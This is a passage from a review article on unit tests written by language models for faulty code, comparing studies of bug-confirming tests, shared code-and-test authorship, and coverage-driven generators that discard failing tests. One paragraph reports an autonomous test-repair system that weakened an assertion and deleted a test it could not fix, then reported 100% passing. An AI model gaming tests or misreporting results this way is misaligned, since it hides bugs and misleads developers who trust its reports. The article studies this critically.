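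GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 74% of attempts when it was given the whole faulty class and a few example assertions, and in 73% without the examples. Across both models and all prompts, the average success rate was 54% with the whole class and about 40% with only the faulty method or no code. Many failures were unrelated to the bug. For example, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only 31% of attempts when prompted to reason step by step, largely because fewer than half of the resulting tests compiled.

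One of the 36 bugs suggests why the models did so well. A method was supposed to make an independent copy of a list of permitted web-page attributes, but changes to the original list also affected the copy. The developer's test makes a copy, adds an item called "invalidAttribute" to the original, and then needs an assertion about whether the copy permits it. A comment above the faulty method says it makes a "deep copy", meaning an independent one. The test's input, the item's name and the comment all suggest the right assertion, even though the code implies the wrong one.

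Much of the work of finding a bug is choosing an input that exposes it. For the shipping function, an experiment that supplies this input would give the model `fee(50)` and ask it to fill in the expected result, 0 or 5. A model that writes the whole test may never try an order of exactly 50.

Bodicoat and colleagues never gave the models correct code to test, so their results can't show how much the faults lowered the success rate. When the models saw the whole class, 71% of the tests failed on the faulty version, but about a quarter of those were false alarms, since they also failed on the fixed version.

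*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that looks even more favourable. Tests written by Gemini 2.5 Flash exposed 20 of 29 real bugs in Python projects (69%), while the projects' existing human-written tests exposed 5 (17%). Line coverage was nearly the same for both.

The model had far more information than the people did. The researchers' system looked up the bug description and the code change that fixed the bug, and could add both to the prompt. One generated test includes comments on what the "buggy version" gets wrong. The people wrote their tests before the bugs existed or without them in mind. Vathana and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance and recommend generating tests when a bug is fixed, since the information is available then.

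Their comparison is therefore weak evidence of whether faulty code misleads a model that doesn't know about the fault. It is still useful evidence about the cause of the problem. If models couldn't write tests for real bugs, information about the intended behaviour would not have helped them so much.

### High mutation scores from correct code

Konstantinou and colleagues also used mutation testing to compare the four older models' assertions with EvoSuite's on the same test inputs. The models scored higher in eleven of twelve comparisons, but by less than 3 percentage points, and both sides scored around 20%. The models could supply up to five assertions per test, and the researchers note that extra assertions can raise the score without being more relevant.

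Comparisons with people show smaller differences. In *Do LLMs Generate Useful Test Oracles?*, Molinelli, Di Grazia and colleagues (2025) had ten open-weight models, with up to 70 billion parameters, rewrite 13,866 assertions from 135 Java projects. Developers had added them all after September 2024, too late for them to be in the models' training data. The generated assertions had an average mutation score of 43%, compared with 45% for the developers' assertions.

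Newer models score higher on simpler material. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues, 2026) had ten configurations of recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, write tests for 100 Python classes. Their average scores ranged from 90.2% to 96.2%, compared with 88.3% for the human-written tests. Because some tests didn't run, the averages cover different subsets of the classes, and the researchers warn that these averages don't establish that the models are better.

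These results are good evidence that models write assertions that check something. They don't show what happens when the code is wrong, because in all three experiments the models worked from code the researchers treated as correct. Molinelli and colleagues also removed any generated assertion that failed on the current code before calculating the score. If one of the 135 projects had a bug, this step would have discarded any assertion that revealed it.

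As the shipping example showed, bug-confirming assertions can raise the mutation score when the code is faulty, so a high score doesn't rule them out. Coverage is a poor guide too. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage correlated only weakly with bug detection for tests generated from buggy code, both within each model's tests and between models.

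### How the faults and programs affect the numbers

Faulty code made the models' tests worse in all of the experiments, but how much worse depended on which faults and programs the researchers chose.

Konstantinou and colleagues seeded their faults by automatically changing small pieces of correct code. This produces thousands of examples in which the right version is known. But the surrounding names and comments usually stay the same, so they still describe the intended behaviour. A programmer who misunderstands the shop's rule may repeat the mistake in the comment, leaving nothing in the file that contradicts the code. Seeded faults therefore probably understate the problem.

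Another experiment by Huang and colleagues fits this view. They gave GPT-4 faulty solutions that varied in how similar they were to the correct one. On APPS, the hardest of the three benchmarks, its tests exposed 59.9% of the faulty programs when the solutions were least similar and 69.8% when they were most similar. The researchers avoided seeded faults because they consider them too different from real ones.

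Program size affects the results in another way. The correct solutions in HumanEval average 59 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), or only a few lines. In a function that small, a fault tends to affect many inputs, so almost any test will run into it and either reveal or confirm it. In a larger program, the fault may matter only for one unusual input, so most tests pass on both the correct and faulty versions and neither reveal nor confirm it. A lower share of bug-confirming tests in a large project therefore doesn't show that the tests are better at finding bugs, because the share of bug-revealing tests is likely to be lower too. On the small tasks, tests written from faulty code alone exposed 42% of the faulty programs. They exposed 31% of the 41 real bugs, which included only bugs for which the models had managed to write a correct test.

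Training data also complicates these experiments. HumanEval, MBPP, APPS and Defects4J have been public for years, so a model may have seen the correct version of a program during training. If so, it could base a test's expected result on that version instead of on the faulty code in the prompt.

Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, found signs of this in eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They started with short public programs for which a model had already written tests that all passed. They changed one line of each program so that it behaved differently, and asked the model in a new session to write passing tests for the changed version. Of the 119,163 tests, 23,977 failed, and 99% of those passed on the original program.

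In one case, the original program reads a number, then reads that many strings and counts how many are distinct. The changed version skips the last string. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten distinct strings and expected the answer 10, but the changed program printed 9.

Haroon and colleagues treat each change as a new requirement, so they count these failures as the models' mistakes. If the changes were bugs, the failing tests, about a fifth of the total, would have revealed them. This is evidence that models don't always follow the code they are given, and the models tested are among the most recent in any of these experiments.

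The researchers attribute the result to patterns the models learned in training. Memory may not fully explain it, since a careful reader could also guess from the rest of the program that it should count every string. The selection of programs also matters, because each model had already tested the original successfully. Harmless edits such as renaming variables also lowered the average pass rate from 100% to 79%, so some tests go wrong after any change to familiar code.

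If memory does play a part, experiments on public code make models look harder to mislead than they would be on a company's private code. Molinelli and colleagues reduced this problem by using recent tests, although the code under test could be older. A model can't have memorised one shop's delivery charges, but it may know that "free shipping from 50" is a common offer and guess that an order of exactly 50 should ship free. If the shop's rule is unusual and the prompt doesn't state it, the model has little evidence of the rule except the code.

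## Experiments in which one model writes both the code and the tests

Most of the faulty programs in those experiments came from other models, automatic tools or human developers. A coding assistant more often tests a program it has just written, so it may both copy the visible code and repeat its own misreading of the task. Hiding the code prevents only the copying, so how much it helps depends on how many of the faulty tests come from copying.

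### Tests written before and after the code

Konstantinou and colleagues ran the most direct experiment, published in July 2026 as *On the risk of coding before testing*. They used five models, all small or older by the standards of late 2026: Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and two from OpenAI, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. The tasks came from three public collections of Python problems: HumanEval+ (164 tasks), MBPP (974) and BigCodeBench (1,140), whose problems are harder and often need external libraries.

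To collect realistic faults, the researchers had each model attempt every task ten times and ran the attempts against the benchmark's tests. They discarded correct programs, programs that crashed and programs that failed more than half of the tests. If several faulty programs remained for a task, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests. The faults in the study are therefore subtle and affect few inputs.

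The models then wrote tests for these programs under several conditions. In the simplest, a model received only the task description in a new session. In others, it received both the description and the faulty program, or the program alone. One condition imitated an ordinary session with an assistant. The conversation contained the request for code, the faulty program as the model's reply, and then a request for unit tests.

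The detection rates given earlier are 25% for tests written from the description alone and 14% for tests written later in the same conversation. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost compared with its own tests from the description alone. The last three columns are for prompts that asked the model to summarise the code first, to reason step by step, or to check its finished tests by answering questions about them.

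| Model | Description and code | Same conversation | Summary first | Step by step | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 17.7 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 13.6 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 7.9 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| Average | 13.2 | 12.7 | 15.5 | 14.4 | 13.4 |

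All 25 losses are statistically significant. (The paper's text gives averages of 11.7 for the same conversation and 13.4 for step-by-step reasoning, but its own figures for the five models average 12.7 and 14.4.)

None of the three prompting methods closed the gap, and all of them still showed the model the faulty code. For example, the bug in `fee` might appear in a summary as "orders over 50 ship free", which looks like a requirement.

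Adding the description to the code increased fault detection by only 1.9 percentage points, and the difference wasn't significant for any model. But in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the share of faulty programs exposed rose by 21 points when a description was added to the faulty code. The choice of faults may explain why the results differ. A description suggests many ordinary inputs, which are enough to expose an obvious fault but not one that affects a single unusual case.

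The selection of hard faults probably also explains why even the best condition missed three-quarters of them. A program that fails only one or two of a benchmark's tests may differ from the correct solution on a case that the description leaves unclear.

### Reaching a fault without detecting it

Konstantinou and colleagues distinguish between triggering a fault and detecting it. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program and the reference version give different outputs. It detects the fault only if it is also a bug-revealing test.

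In the shipping example, any assertion about `fee(50)` triggers the fault, but only `fee(50) == 0` detects it.

Konstantinou and colleagues found that tests written from the description alone had the highest detection rates but often the lowest triggering rates. Models that saw the code were often better at choosing an input that triggered the bug, but were then more likely to give the wrong expected result. One possible reason is that a model can see from the code which boundary values to test. A model that reads `total > 50` has good reason to try an order of exactly 50, but the same line would also lead it to expect a fee of 5.

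This pattern is what one would expect if the models copied the code's behaviour. But the researchers didn't measure how many of the wrong expected results matched the faulty program's output, so there is no direct count of bug-confirming tests.

The number of tests doesn't explain the gap. In total, the five models wrote 11,957 tests from the description alone, 12,899 in the same-conversation condition and 19,192 with the self-check prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote almost twice as many tests with the self-check prompt as from the description alone, but they detected fewer faults. GPT-5-mini wrote fewer tests from the description alone than in any other condition, but detected more faults with them.

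Coverage doesn't explain it either. Tests written from the description ran 97.4% of the code's lines on average, compared with 97.3% for tests written from both the description and the code and 96.8% for those written in the same conversation.

The researchers also weakened the task descriptions to see whether the benefit depended on their quality. For MBPP, they used three existing variants of each description: one with details removed, one with vaguer words and one with altered syntax and formatting. Tests written from these variants still detected more faults than tests written from the code and the original description together, by 14.0, 11.6 and 10.6 points on average. For some models, a weakened description worked better than the original.

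This is encouraging for teams with imperfect requirements, but it doesn't cover the case where a vague request misleads the model both when it writes the code and when it writes the tests. The faulty programs came from the original descriptions, and the researchers weakened only the descriptions the models used to write the tests.

### Visible code and shared authorship

Konstantinou and colleagues describe their results as a warning about using one model to write both the code and the tests. How far the results support that warning depends on who wrote each faulty program and who wrote its tests.

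In the same-conversation condition, the researchers inserted a previously collected program as the model's reply instead of having the model write one, so that every condition would have the same faults. They write that the user then asks "the same model" for tests, but their account of how they selected faults mentions only one program per task, so all five models may have been given the same one.

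The percentages suggest that each model had its own set of programs. Claude Haiku 4.5's five losses all correspond to whole numbers of programs out of 132 (9.1 points is 12 programs, for example), and GPT-4.1-mini's to whole numbers out of 198. If each model did have its own set, the models were probably testing their own earlier mistakes.

Each model tested only its own programs, writing some tests from the description and others from the code, so any tendency to repeat its own misreading could affect both sets. Comparing the two conditions largely cancels out that tendency and leaves the effect of seeing the code.

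The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a model's tests are worse at finding a fault when the model can see the faulty code. It doesn't show whether a model tests its own code worse than another model would. The description-only tests missed 75% of the faults. The model may have missed some of these because it misread the description the same way in both the code and the tests, but it surely missed others because it didn't think of the right input. Separating the two would require another tester.

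The results suggest that it makes little difference whether the model appears to have written the code. Pasting the program into a new session led to an average drop of 13.2 points, and presenting it as the model's own earlier reply led to a drop of 12.7. If the model were defending its earlier work, it would have done worse in the second case. However, the inserted reply imitates a real session imperfectly, because a real session could also contain the plans and explanations that led to the code.

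A second experiment from July 2026 confirms the effect of visible code with a newer model. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) had Claude models write short Python functions from brief requests that left some edge cases unstated. Any faults were the models' own mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests from the same requests and was told to try invalid inputs and edge cases. On 24 faulty functions, its tests caught 7 faults when it hadn't seen the code and none when it had.

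The same model caught all 24 faults, with or without the code, when it also had a list of rules for how the function should behave. A description gave no such protection in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues. The rules contained information that the model writing the code had never received, and the prompt asked for one test per rule. A description that the model has already misread, or that omits the edge case, is less useful for checking the code.

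Haeri and Ghelichi also provide a comparison for the 25% detection rate. They had five models solve 24 HumanEval problems and then write tests for their own solutions from the problem descriptions. Of 360 solutions, 22 were faulty, and the tests failed on 14 of those. The sample is small, and a test could fail because its expected result was wrong. But a model that tests its own code without seeing it can evidently catch a good share of its mistakes when the easy ones have not been filtered out.

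### Are models misled more by their own code?

Huang and colleagues compared a model's own code with code from other sources. For each model, they measured how much the share of correct tests fell when the prompt contained faulty code instead of correct code. Every prompt also included the task description. The average fall was 17.1 percentage points with code from other sources and 8.5 with the model's own code. The difference appeared on all three benchmarks but was smaller on HumanEval (10.5 and 7.7 points) than on MBPP (23.2 and 9.6) or APPS (17.5 and 8.2).

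The average suggests that a model is safer with its own faulty code than with someone else's, but the eleven models differ widely. When each model's results are averaged over the three benchmarks, six models show a smaller fall with their own code and the other five show a larger one.

Four older models (Llama 3 8B, CodeLlama 7B and two versions of GPT-3.5) account for the whole difference. For the remaining seven, the average fall was 9.2 points with other code and 10.4 with their own. This shows how much the headline figure depends on a few models, though leaving models out after seeing their results is not a fair test.

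Some individual figures are also hard to interpret. On MBPP, CodeLlama's tests were correct 27.8 points more often when it saw its own faulty code than when it saw its own correct code. Faulty code is unlikely to have helped that much, so chance or differences between the programs probably played a large part. The comparison has no significance test.

The finding is consistent with the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, since in both studies a model's own faulty code made its tests worse on average. The studies appear to disagree about how serious this is partly because they measure different things. Suppose a model writes ten tests for the shipping function, and only one uses an order of exactly 50. If that test expects a fee of 5, the other nine are still correct, but none of the ten detects the fault. Huang and colleagues would record a loss of 10 points, while Konstantinou and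 colleagues would record a complete failure.

The faults also differ. Huang and colleagues took the other code from a random wrong attempt by one of eleven models, some of them weak. A stronger model's own mistakes may affect fewer inputs and so make fewer of its tests wrong. Its own code would then appear to harm its tests less, even if it copied from that code just as often. Konstantinou and colleagues deliberately kept the faults that affect few inputs. A set of mostly correct tests can miss such faults.

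Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing a model's own programs with equally faulty programs by other models, which neither study did.

### Changing the model that writes the tests

A simple comparison between two models can give a misleading measure of how many faults are missed because one model wrote both the code and the tests. If model B finds more faults in model A's code than A does, B may just be a better tester. A may also find more faults in B's code than in its own because B's faults are easier to detect.

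A fair comparison needs both models in both roles. Let d(T, C) be the share of faults in model C's programs that model T's tests detect. The cost of shared authorship for models A and B is then

cost = ½·[d(A, B) + d(B, A)] − ½·[d(A, A) + d(B, B)]

The formula gives a positive value if the models test each other's code better than their own. In each half of the formula, each model writes code once and tests once, so differences in testing skill and in the difficulty of the faults cancel out, as long as their effects are additive.

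*Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents, calls the independence of checks written by the same model its "most consequential open problem". It proposes testing faulty work from model A with checks written by A and then by B. This design tests only A's work, so if B's checks caught more faults, the reason could be that B writes better checks in general. The paper also cites an experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues in which two copies of one model worked in sequence. When either copy failed, both failed 90% of the time. Using a different model weakened this link, but a difference in company alone did not. Both copies were doing the work, so the result doesn't measure how well one would test the other.

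#### Shared blind spots in the choice of inputs

*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) studied programs that need repair because an upgrade to Python, Node.js or SQLite changed some behaviour without causing an error. Four models chose repairs from menus of code fragments, and each model also wrote test inputs. The researchers used every model's inputs to check every model's repairs, which makes this the most complete exchange of coding and testing roles among these experiments.

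The expected results came from running the original program on the old software. This meant no model could confirm a bug by writing a wrong assertion, so the experiment measures only whether a model overlooks the same inputs when testing the program as when repairing it.

The table shows the percentage of wrong repairs that got past the checks on the 21 tasks for which all four models wrote usable inputs. Lower is better, and the figures in bold are for models checking their own repairs.

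| Inputs written by | GPT-5.6-luna's repairs | Qwen3-8B's repairs | gpt-oss-20b's repairs | qwen3.6-35b's repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | **0.0** | 15.7 | 12.5 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0 | **14.3** | 17.9 | 10.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.0 | 25.7 | **26.8** | 2.1 |
| qwen3.6-35b | 40.0 | 15.7 | 21.4 | **23.4** |

On average, 16.1% of wrong repairs got past the model's own inputs and 18.7% got past another model's. Chen and colleagues conclude that the ability of the model writing the inputs may matter more than its independence, since inputs from GPT-5.6-luna, the strongest of the four models, worked best overall.

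The average again combines opposite results. GPT-5.6-luna and Qwen3-8B were the best, or tied for best, at checking their own repairs, while gpt-oss-20b and qwen3.6-35b were the worst at checking theirs. Applying the formula to each pair of models shows a disadvantage from shared authorship in two of the six pairs and an advantage in the other four. The researchers made this comparison after seeing their main results, and it included only 30 to 70 wrong repairs per model, so it can't establish whether shared authorship helps or hurts checking.

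In a later part of the study, which is closer to ordinary use, models wrote a complete new program and one to five tests in a single reply, this time with their own expected results. Nine of gpt-oss-20b's wrong programs passed all their accompanying tests. A single extra input, which the researchers took from the upgrade's release notes, revealed the bugs in eight of them. The model's tests had missed the changed behaviour even though it had been given those notes.

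#### Different testers with their own expected results

Haeri and Ghelichi let the tester supply the expected results too. They gave six models the same requests and checked the resulting tests on 48 functions written by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 30 of which were faulty. The testers didn't see the code. The table leaves out the runs in which the testers also had the list of rules.

| Model writing the tests | Faulty functions rejected | Correct functions rejected |
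|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73% | 89% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80% | 56% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 77% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written half of the functions, and its tests rejected every faulty one. The four OpenAI models did worse on both measures. If shared authorship were the main problem, one would expect the opposite.

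The GPT-4o-mini results show that a model from a different company can be a poor checker. Its tests passed 27% of the faulty functions and only 11% of the correct ones, so a pass would raise the probability that a function was faulty. The comparison is rough because the correct functions all came from three tasks and the faulty ones from five others. Even so, tests that reject 16 of 18 correct functions would be nearly useless to a programmer.

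The table can't show that Claude Sonnet 4.6 has no blind spots of its own. In the paper's main experiment, the same model tested the same 30 faulty functions with nominally the same prompt and rejected only 18 (60%). The later run, which accessed the model through a different service, rejected all 30. The difference between these two runs of one tester is about as large as the differences between testers in the table.

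In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6's tests caught 11 of 15 faulty functions written by Haiku 4.5, 7 of 15 of its own, and 2 of 11 by Opus 4.8. The researchers think that stronger models leave subtler bugs, which would explain the order without Sonnet being especially bad at testing its own code. On a related set of tasks, GPT-5.3-codex's tests rejected 16 of its own 18 faulty programs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's rejected 20 of its own 24.

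#### Adding a second company's model

Measurement errors can easily look like an effect of using different models. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write tests for existing Python projects. Either the same model or OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra then added tests to kill the surviving mutants. An early analysis found 217 mutants that were killed only when GPT-5.6-terra added the tests and none that were killed only when Claude did, a difference far too large to be chance.

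Nearly all of the difference came from a limit on the length of Claude's replies, which cut off its longer answers. The software counted those answers as having killed no mutants. After Otterson corrected this, the difference shrank to five mutants and was no longer statistically significant.

A second experiment gave both models the same starting tests, with five repetitions on each of four projects. On average, GPT-5.6-terra killed 17.8 percentage points more of the surviving mutants than Claude did. But a single repetition, in which Claude's reply again hit a length limit, accounted for 59% of the additional kills. Otterson presents the result as a comparison of two particular set-ups, not as evidence that a different company's model is a better critic.

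Neither model had written the projects as part of the experiment, and the software removed any test that failed on the original code. The study is therefore about finding gaps in tests for code assumed to be correct, not about whether a model repeats its own coding mistakes in its tests.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, October 2026) compared a fresh session with a new model more directly. An AI agent built software from a specification and wrote its own tests. A verifier then wrote further tests, either in a fresh session or using a model from another provider. On three services with a total of 46 planted faults, the tests from the fresh session detected significantly more faults than the builder's tests. Using a model from another provider did not improve detection further.

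This suggests that a fresh session may bring most of the benefit, at least for faults of this kind. The fresh verifier also found ambiguities in the specification, though it occasionally expected the wrong result. But Sion and April had added the faults to programs that the builder wrote correctly. The builder's tests missed these faults because the tests didn't cover certain interactions between operations, not because the builder had misread the specification. A second model would be most likely to help when the first has misunderstood the task, and the planted faults didn't include that case.

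## Test generators that keep only passing tests, and what those tests do later

In most of the experiments so far, researchers kept every test a model wrote, whether it passed or failed. Many tools that programmers use instead run each new test and discard or rewrite it if it fails, so every test they deliver passes. When the code is faulty, this removes tests that reveal bugs along with tests that are wrong.

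### How a coverage-driven generator works

Meta, the company behind Facebook and Instagram, built an early tool of this kind called TestGen-LLM, which Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues (2024) describe in *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta*. CoverAgent is an open-source tool inspired by it. CoverUp, which Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger (2024) introduced in a paper of the same name, works in a similar way for Python. The details differ, but the basic loop is the same:

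1. Run the existing tests and record which lines and branches they miss.
2. Show the model the code and ask for tests that reach more of it.
3. Build and run the new tests.
4. If a test fails, discard it or ask the model to repair it.
5. Keep a test if it passes and adds coverage.
6. Repeat until coverage reaches a target or the attempts run out.

Suppose a model proposes four tests for the faulty shipping function, which charges 5 on an order of exactly 50. The tool handles them in this order:

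| Proposed test | Result on the faulty code | New code reached | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fee(80) == 0` | Passes | The condition and `return 0` | Keep |
| `fee(50) == 0` | Fails, because the code returns 5 | Not considered | Discard or repair |
| `fee(50) == 5` | Passes | `return 5` | Keep |
| `fee(20) == 5` | Passes | None | Discard |

The tool discards the bug-revealing test at step 4. It then keeps the bug-confirming test, `fee(50) == 5`, and discards a correct one, `fee(20) == 5`, because the correct test covers no new code. The remaining tests pass with 100% coverage and confirm the bug. If `fee(20) == 5` had come first, the tool would have kept it and dropped `fee(50) == 5`, and no test would have checked an order of 50.

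CoverUp repairs tests by sending the model a follow-up prompt with the error message and the instruction "Modify the test to correct it". In one of the paper's examples, a test sets a placeholder text with a space at each end and checks that the program reports its length as 11 characters, which excludes the spaces. The program reports 13. Either number could be the intended one, but the prompt doesn't mention that the program might be wrong. Given a prompt like this, a model could change `fee(50) == 0` to `fee(50) == 5`.

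Many repairs correctly fix a mistake in the test, though. In another of the paper's examples, the program under test generates made-up personal data. The model expected the blood types "0+" and "0-", written with a zero, but the program correctly writes them with the letter O. Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger attribute nearly 40% of CoverUp's successful tests to these continued conversations, so a tool without them would produce far fewer tests.

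### Why the tools blame the test

Alshahwan and colleagues acknowledge that a failing test may reveal a fault, but they consider a wrong assertion more likely. They wanted the process to be fully automatic, and without a source of correct results the tool can't distinguish a fault from a wrong assertion. In an evaluation on two Instagram products, 75% of the generated tests built, 57% passed five times in a row, and 25% also added coverage. The requirement to pass five times therefore removed 18% of all the generated tests, including any that revealed a bug.

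Engineers at Meta review the remaining tests before adding them to the code, and they accepted 73% of TestGen-LLM's recommendations. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* explains that the reviewers are there partly to check that each test should pass. A careful reviewer could reject `fee(50) == 5`, but couldn't restore `fee(50) == 0`, because the tool never shows it. The same paper uses the term "Regression Only Trap" for the general problem that a test required to pass on the current version can't catch a bug in that version.

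Until November 2025, Meta also looked for useful tests among those that another of its generators rejected. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 29 of 13,001 tests, or 0.2%, failed on a proposed code change but passed on the previous version. Such a result could mean that the change broke something or that it altered the code's behavior intentionally. Meta stopped the search because it found so little.

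This method can find only bugs that a change introduces into existing behaviour. A correct test for an older bug, or for a bug in a new feature, fails on both versions. The 0.2% is therefore a low estimate of the share of rejected tests that were right. Tests that a model wrote to fail on a risky change were more useful. Becker and colleagues reported 41 such failures to engineers, who confirmed eight as bugs, four of them serious. Dismissing a false alarm took an engineer a few minutes at most.

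MockMill, a newer tool described in *Improving LLM-Driven Test Generation by Learning from Mocking Information* (2026), still treats every failure as a problem with the test by default. It sends error messages back to the model until all tests pass or it reaches a limit, and leaves it to users to inspect failing tests if they suspect a bug in the code.

A model told to make a test pass can also weaken or delete the test instead of copying the wrong result into it. Lee (2026), in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, analysed 300 reports from a system that wrote and repaired tests for the screens of a business application over 126 days. In one case, the fourth repair replaced a check that a value was exactly 5 with a check that accepts any number except zero. In another, the system deleted a test it had failed to repair, and its final report then showed that 100% of tests passed. Both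 are individual cases involving interface tests, which are harder to keep stable than unit tests.

For the shipping function, changing the expected fee from 0 to 5 creates a bug-confirming test. Loosening the assertion to `fee(50) >= 0` creates a test that passes on both the faulty and the corrected code, and deleting the assertion leaves the order of 50 untested. All three repairs hide the bug, but only the first creates a test that will fail when someone fixes the code.

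### Three tools on faulty student programs

*Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs* (Mathews and Nagappan, 2024) gave an early demonstration of how these rules affect tests written for faulty code. The study used 287 faulty student programs from four exercises in an introductory Python course in Singapore. Each program passed at least one of the course's tests and failed at least one. The researchers had GitHub Copilot, CoverAgent and CoverUp write tests for every program from scratch, then ran those tests on the faulty program and on a reference solution. CoverAgent and CoverUp used GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

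At the time, Copilot's test command wrote tests without running them, so it didn't filter out failing ones. The table shows what happened to each tool's final test suites (a suite is all the tests for one program).

| Outcome for the suite | Copilot | CoverAgent | CoverUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on the faulty program, passes on the reference | 194 (67.6%) | 0 | 0 |
| Fails on both | 66 (23.0%) | 0 | 0 |
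| Passes on both | 15 (5.2%) | 116 (40.4%) | 29 (31.9%) |
| Passes on the faulty program, fails on the reference | 12 (4.2%) | 171 (59.6%) | 62 (68.1%) |
| Programs with a final suite | 287 | 287 | 91 |

About two-thirds of Copilot's suites revealed the bug, and 4.2% confirmed it. The other two tools couldn't deliver a suite that revealed a bug, because they kept only passing tests. Well over half of the suites they delivered confirmed the bug.

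The percentages refer to suites, not individual tests. A suite of ten tests that all pass on the faulty program counts as confirming the bug if one of them fails on the reference. Counting by suite also makes Copilot look somewhat better than it was, because a suite with one bug-confirming test and another test that fails on the faulty program appears in the row for suites that fail on both programs. Up to 78 of Copilot's 287 suites (27.2%) could therefore have included a bug-confirming test, which is still less than half of CoverAgent's share.

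CoverUp's 68.1% covers only the 91 programs for which the tool produced a suite. For the other 196, its repairs failed and it delivered nothing, which is at least less misleading than delivering a wrong test that passes. Of all 287 programs, 21.6% ended up with a suite that confirmed the bug.

The three tools also differ in their prompts and in how many attempts they make, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. The rejected tests, which Mathews and Nagappan recovered from inside the tools, provide more direct evidence. Of these, 470 of CoverAgent's 1,766 (27%) and 400 of CoverUp's 635 (63%) failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference. The models had often written tests for the right behaviour, which the tools then discarded. These shares are far higher than Meta's 0.2%, partly because a failing test is much more likely to be worth reading when the code is likely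 to be wrong. Every program in this study was faulty, while most changes at a large company are not.

CoverAgent also tells the model not to write more tests like those that failed. Mathews and Nagappan point out that the model may then avoid the faulty part of the code altogether.

Test generators can write bug-confirming tests even without a filter. The paper's simplest example is a function, `find_sum`, that returns `a + b + 1`. Copilot, which had no filter, wrote five assertions for it, including that the sum of 1 and 2 is 4 and the sum of 0 and 0 is 1. All five confirm the bug, even though the function's name shows what it should do.

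From January 2016 to May 2019, the Morse code table in SymPy, a Python library for mathematics, had four dashes for the digit 1, without the dot that should come first. Mathews and Nagappan ran the test generators CoverAgent and CoverUp on this version, and both discarded correct tests that encoded a 1 because they failed. The remaining tests didn't assert the wrong Morse code, but they left the encoding of 1 untested.

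A coverage target can create such a gap even if the model never writes a failing test. A date function in Django, a web framework, crashed on dates that included a time zone. The tools reached high coverage with other dates and stopped before properly testing different time zones.

Copilot's testing feature for .NET no longer works like the 2024 version. According to Microsoft (2026), it builds and runs its tests, "detects failures and attempts to fix them", and reruns them until they are stable. Microsoft also says the feature doesn't modify production code outside the test generation process, so most fixes will presumably be changes to the tests. The low rate of bug-confirming suites in the 2024 study may therefore not hold for the newer feature.

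### Seeding faults in real pull requests

The student programs were short, and Mathews and Nagappan tested each one only once. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, October 2026) used large projects and followed the tests as the code changed. The study covered 145 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project reviews before merging. Fifty came from SciPy, a library for scientific computing, 50 from Qiskit, IBM's framework for quantum computing, and 45 from pandas, a library for data analysis. Each pull request changed some code that the project's own tests didn't reach.

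The researchers treated the merged code as correct and added faults in three steps:

1. They automatically made small changes, such as replacing `+` with `-`, to the functions that each pull request modified and to closely related ones. This gave 60,780 mutants.
2. They ran the project's own tests and discarded every mutant that the tests detected, since a project would normally reject such a change.
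3. They showed a model both the original and the mutated function, and gave it up to eight attempts to write a test that told them apart. If it failed, they discarded the mutant, which might not differ from the original in any way that a test could detect.

This left about 17,500 faults that the projects' tests missed but that some test could find. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for nearly every one. It had the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it, and the diff between them, but never the correct version. It could revise each test for up to six turns, until the test passed on the faulty code and covered the changed lines.

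An ordinary generator would have discarded any test that still failed after the last turn. Charoosaei and colleagues kept those tests because, without them, none of the remaining tests could have revealed a bug.

| Outcome for the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Confirms the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes on both versions | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
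| Fails on both versions | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |
| Number of tests | 3,483 | 3,355 | 9,578 |

In each project, the tests confirmed the fault 3.5 to 6.5 times as often as they revealed it. An ordinary generator would give a programmer only the tests that pass on the faulty code. Of these, 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas confirmed the fault.

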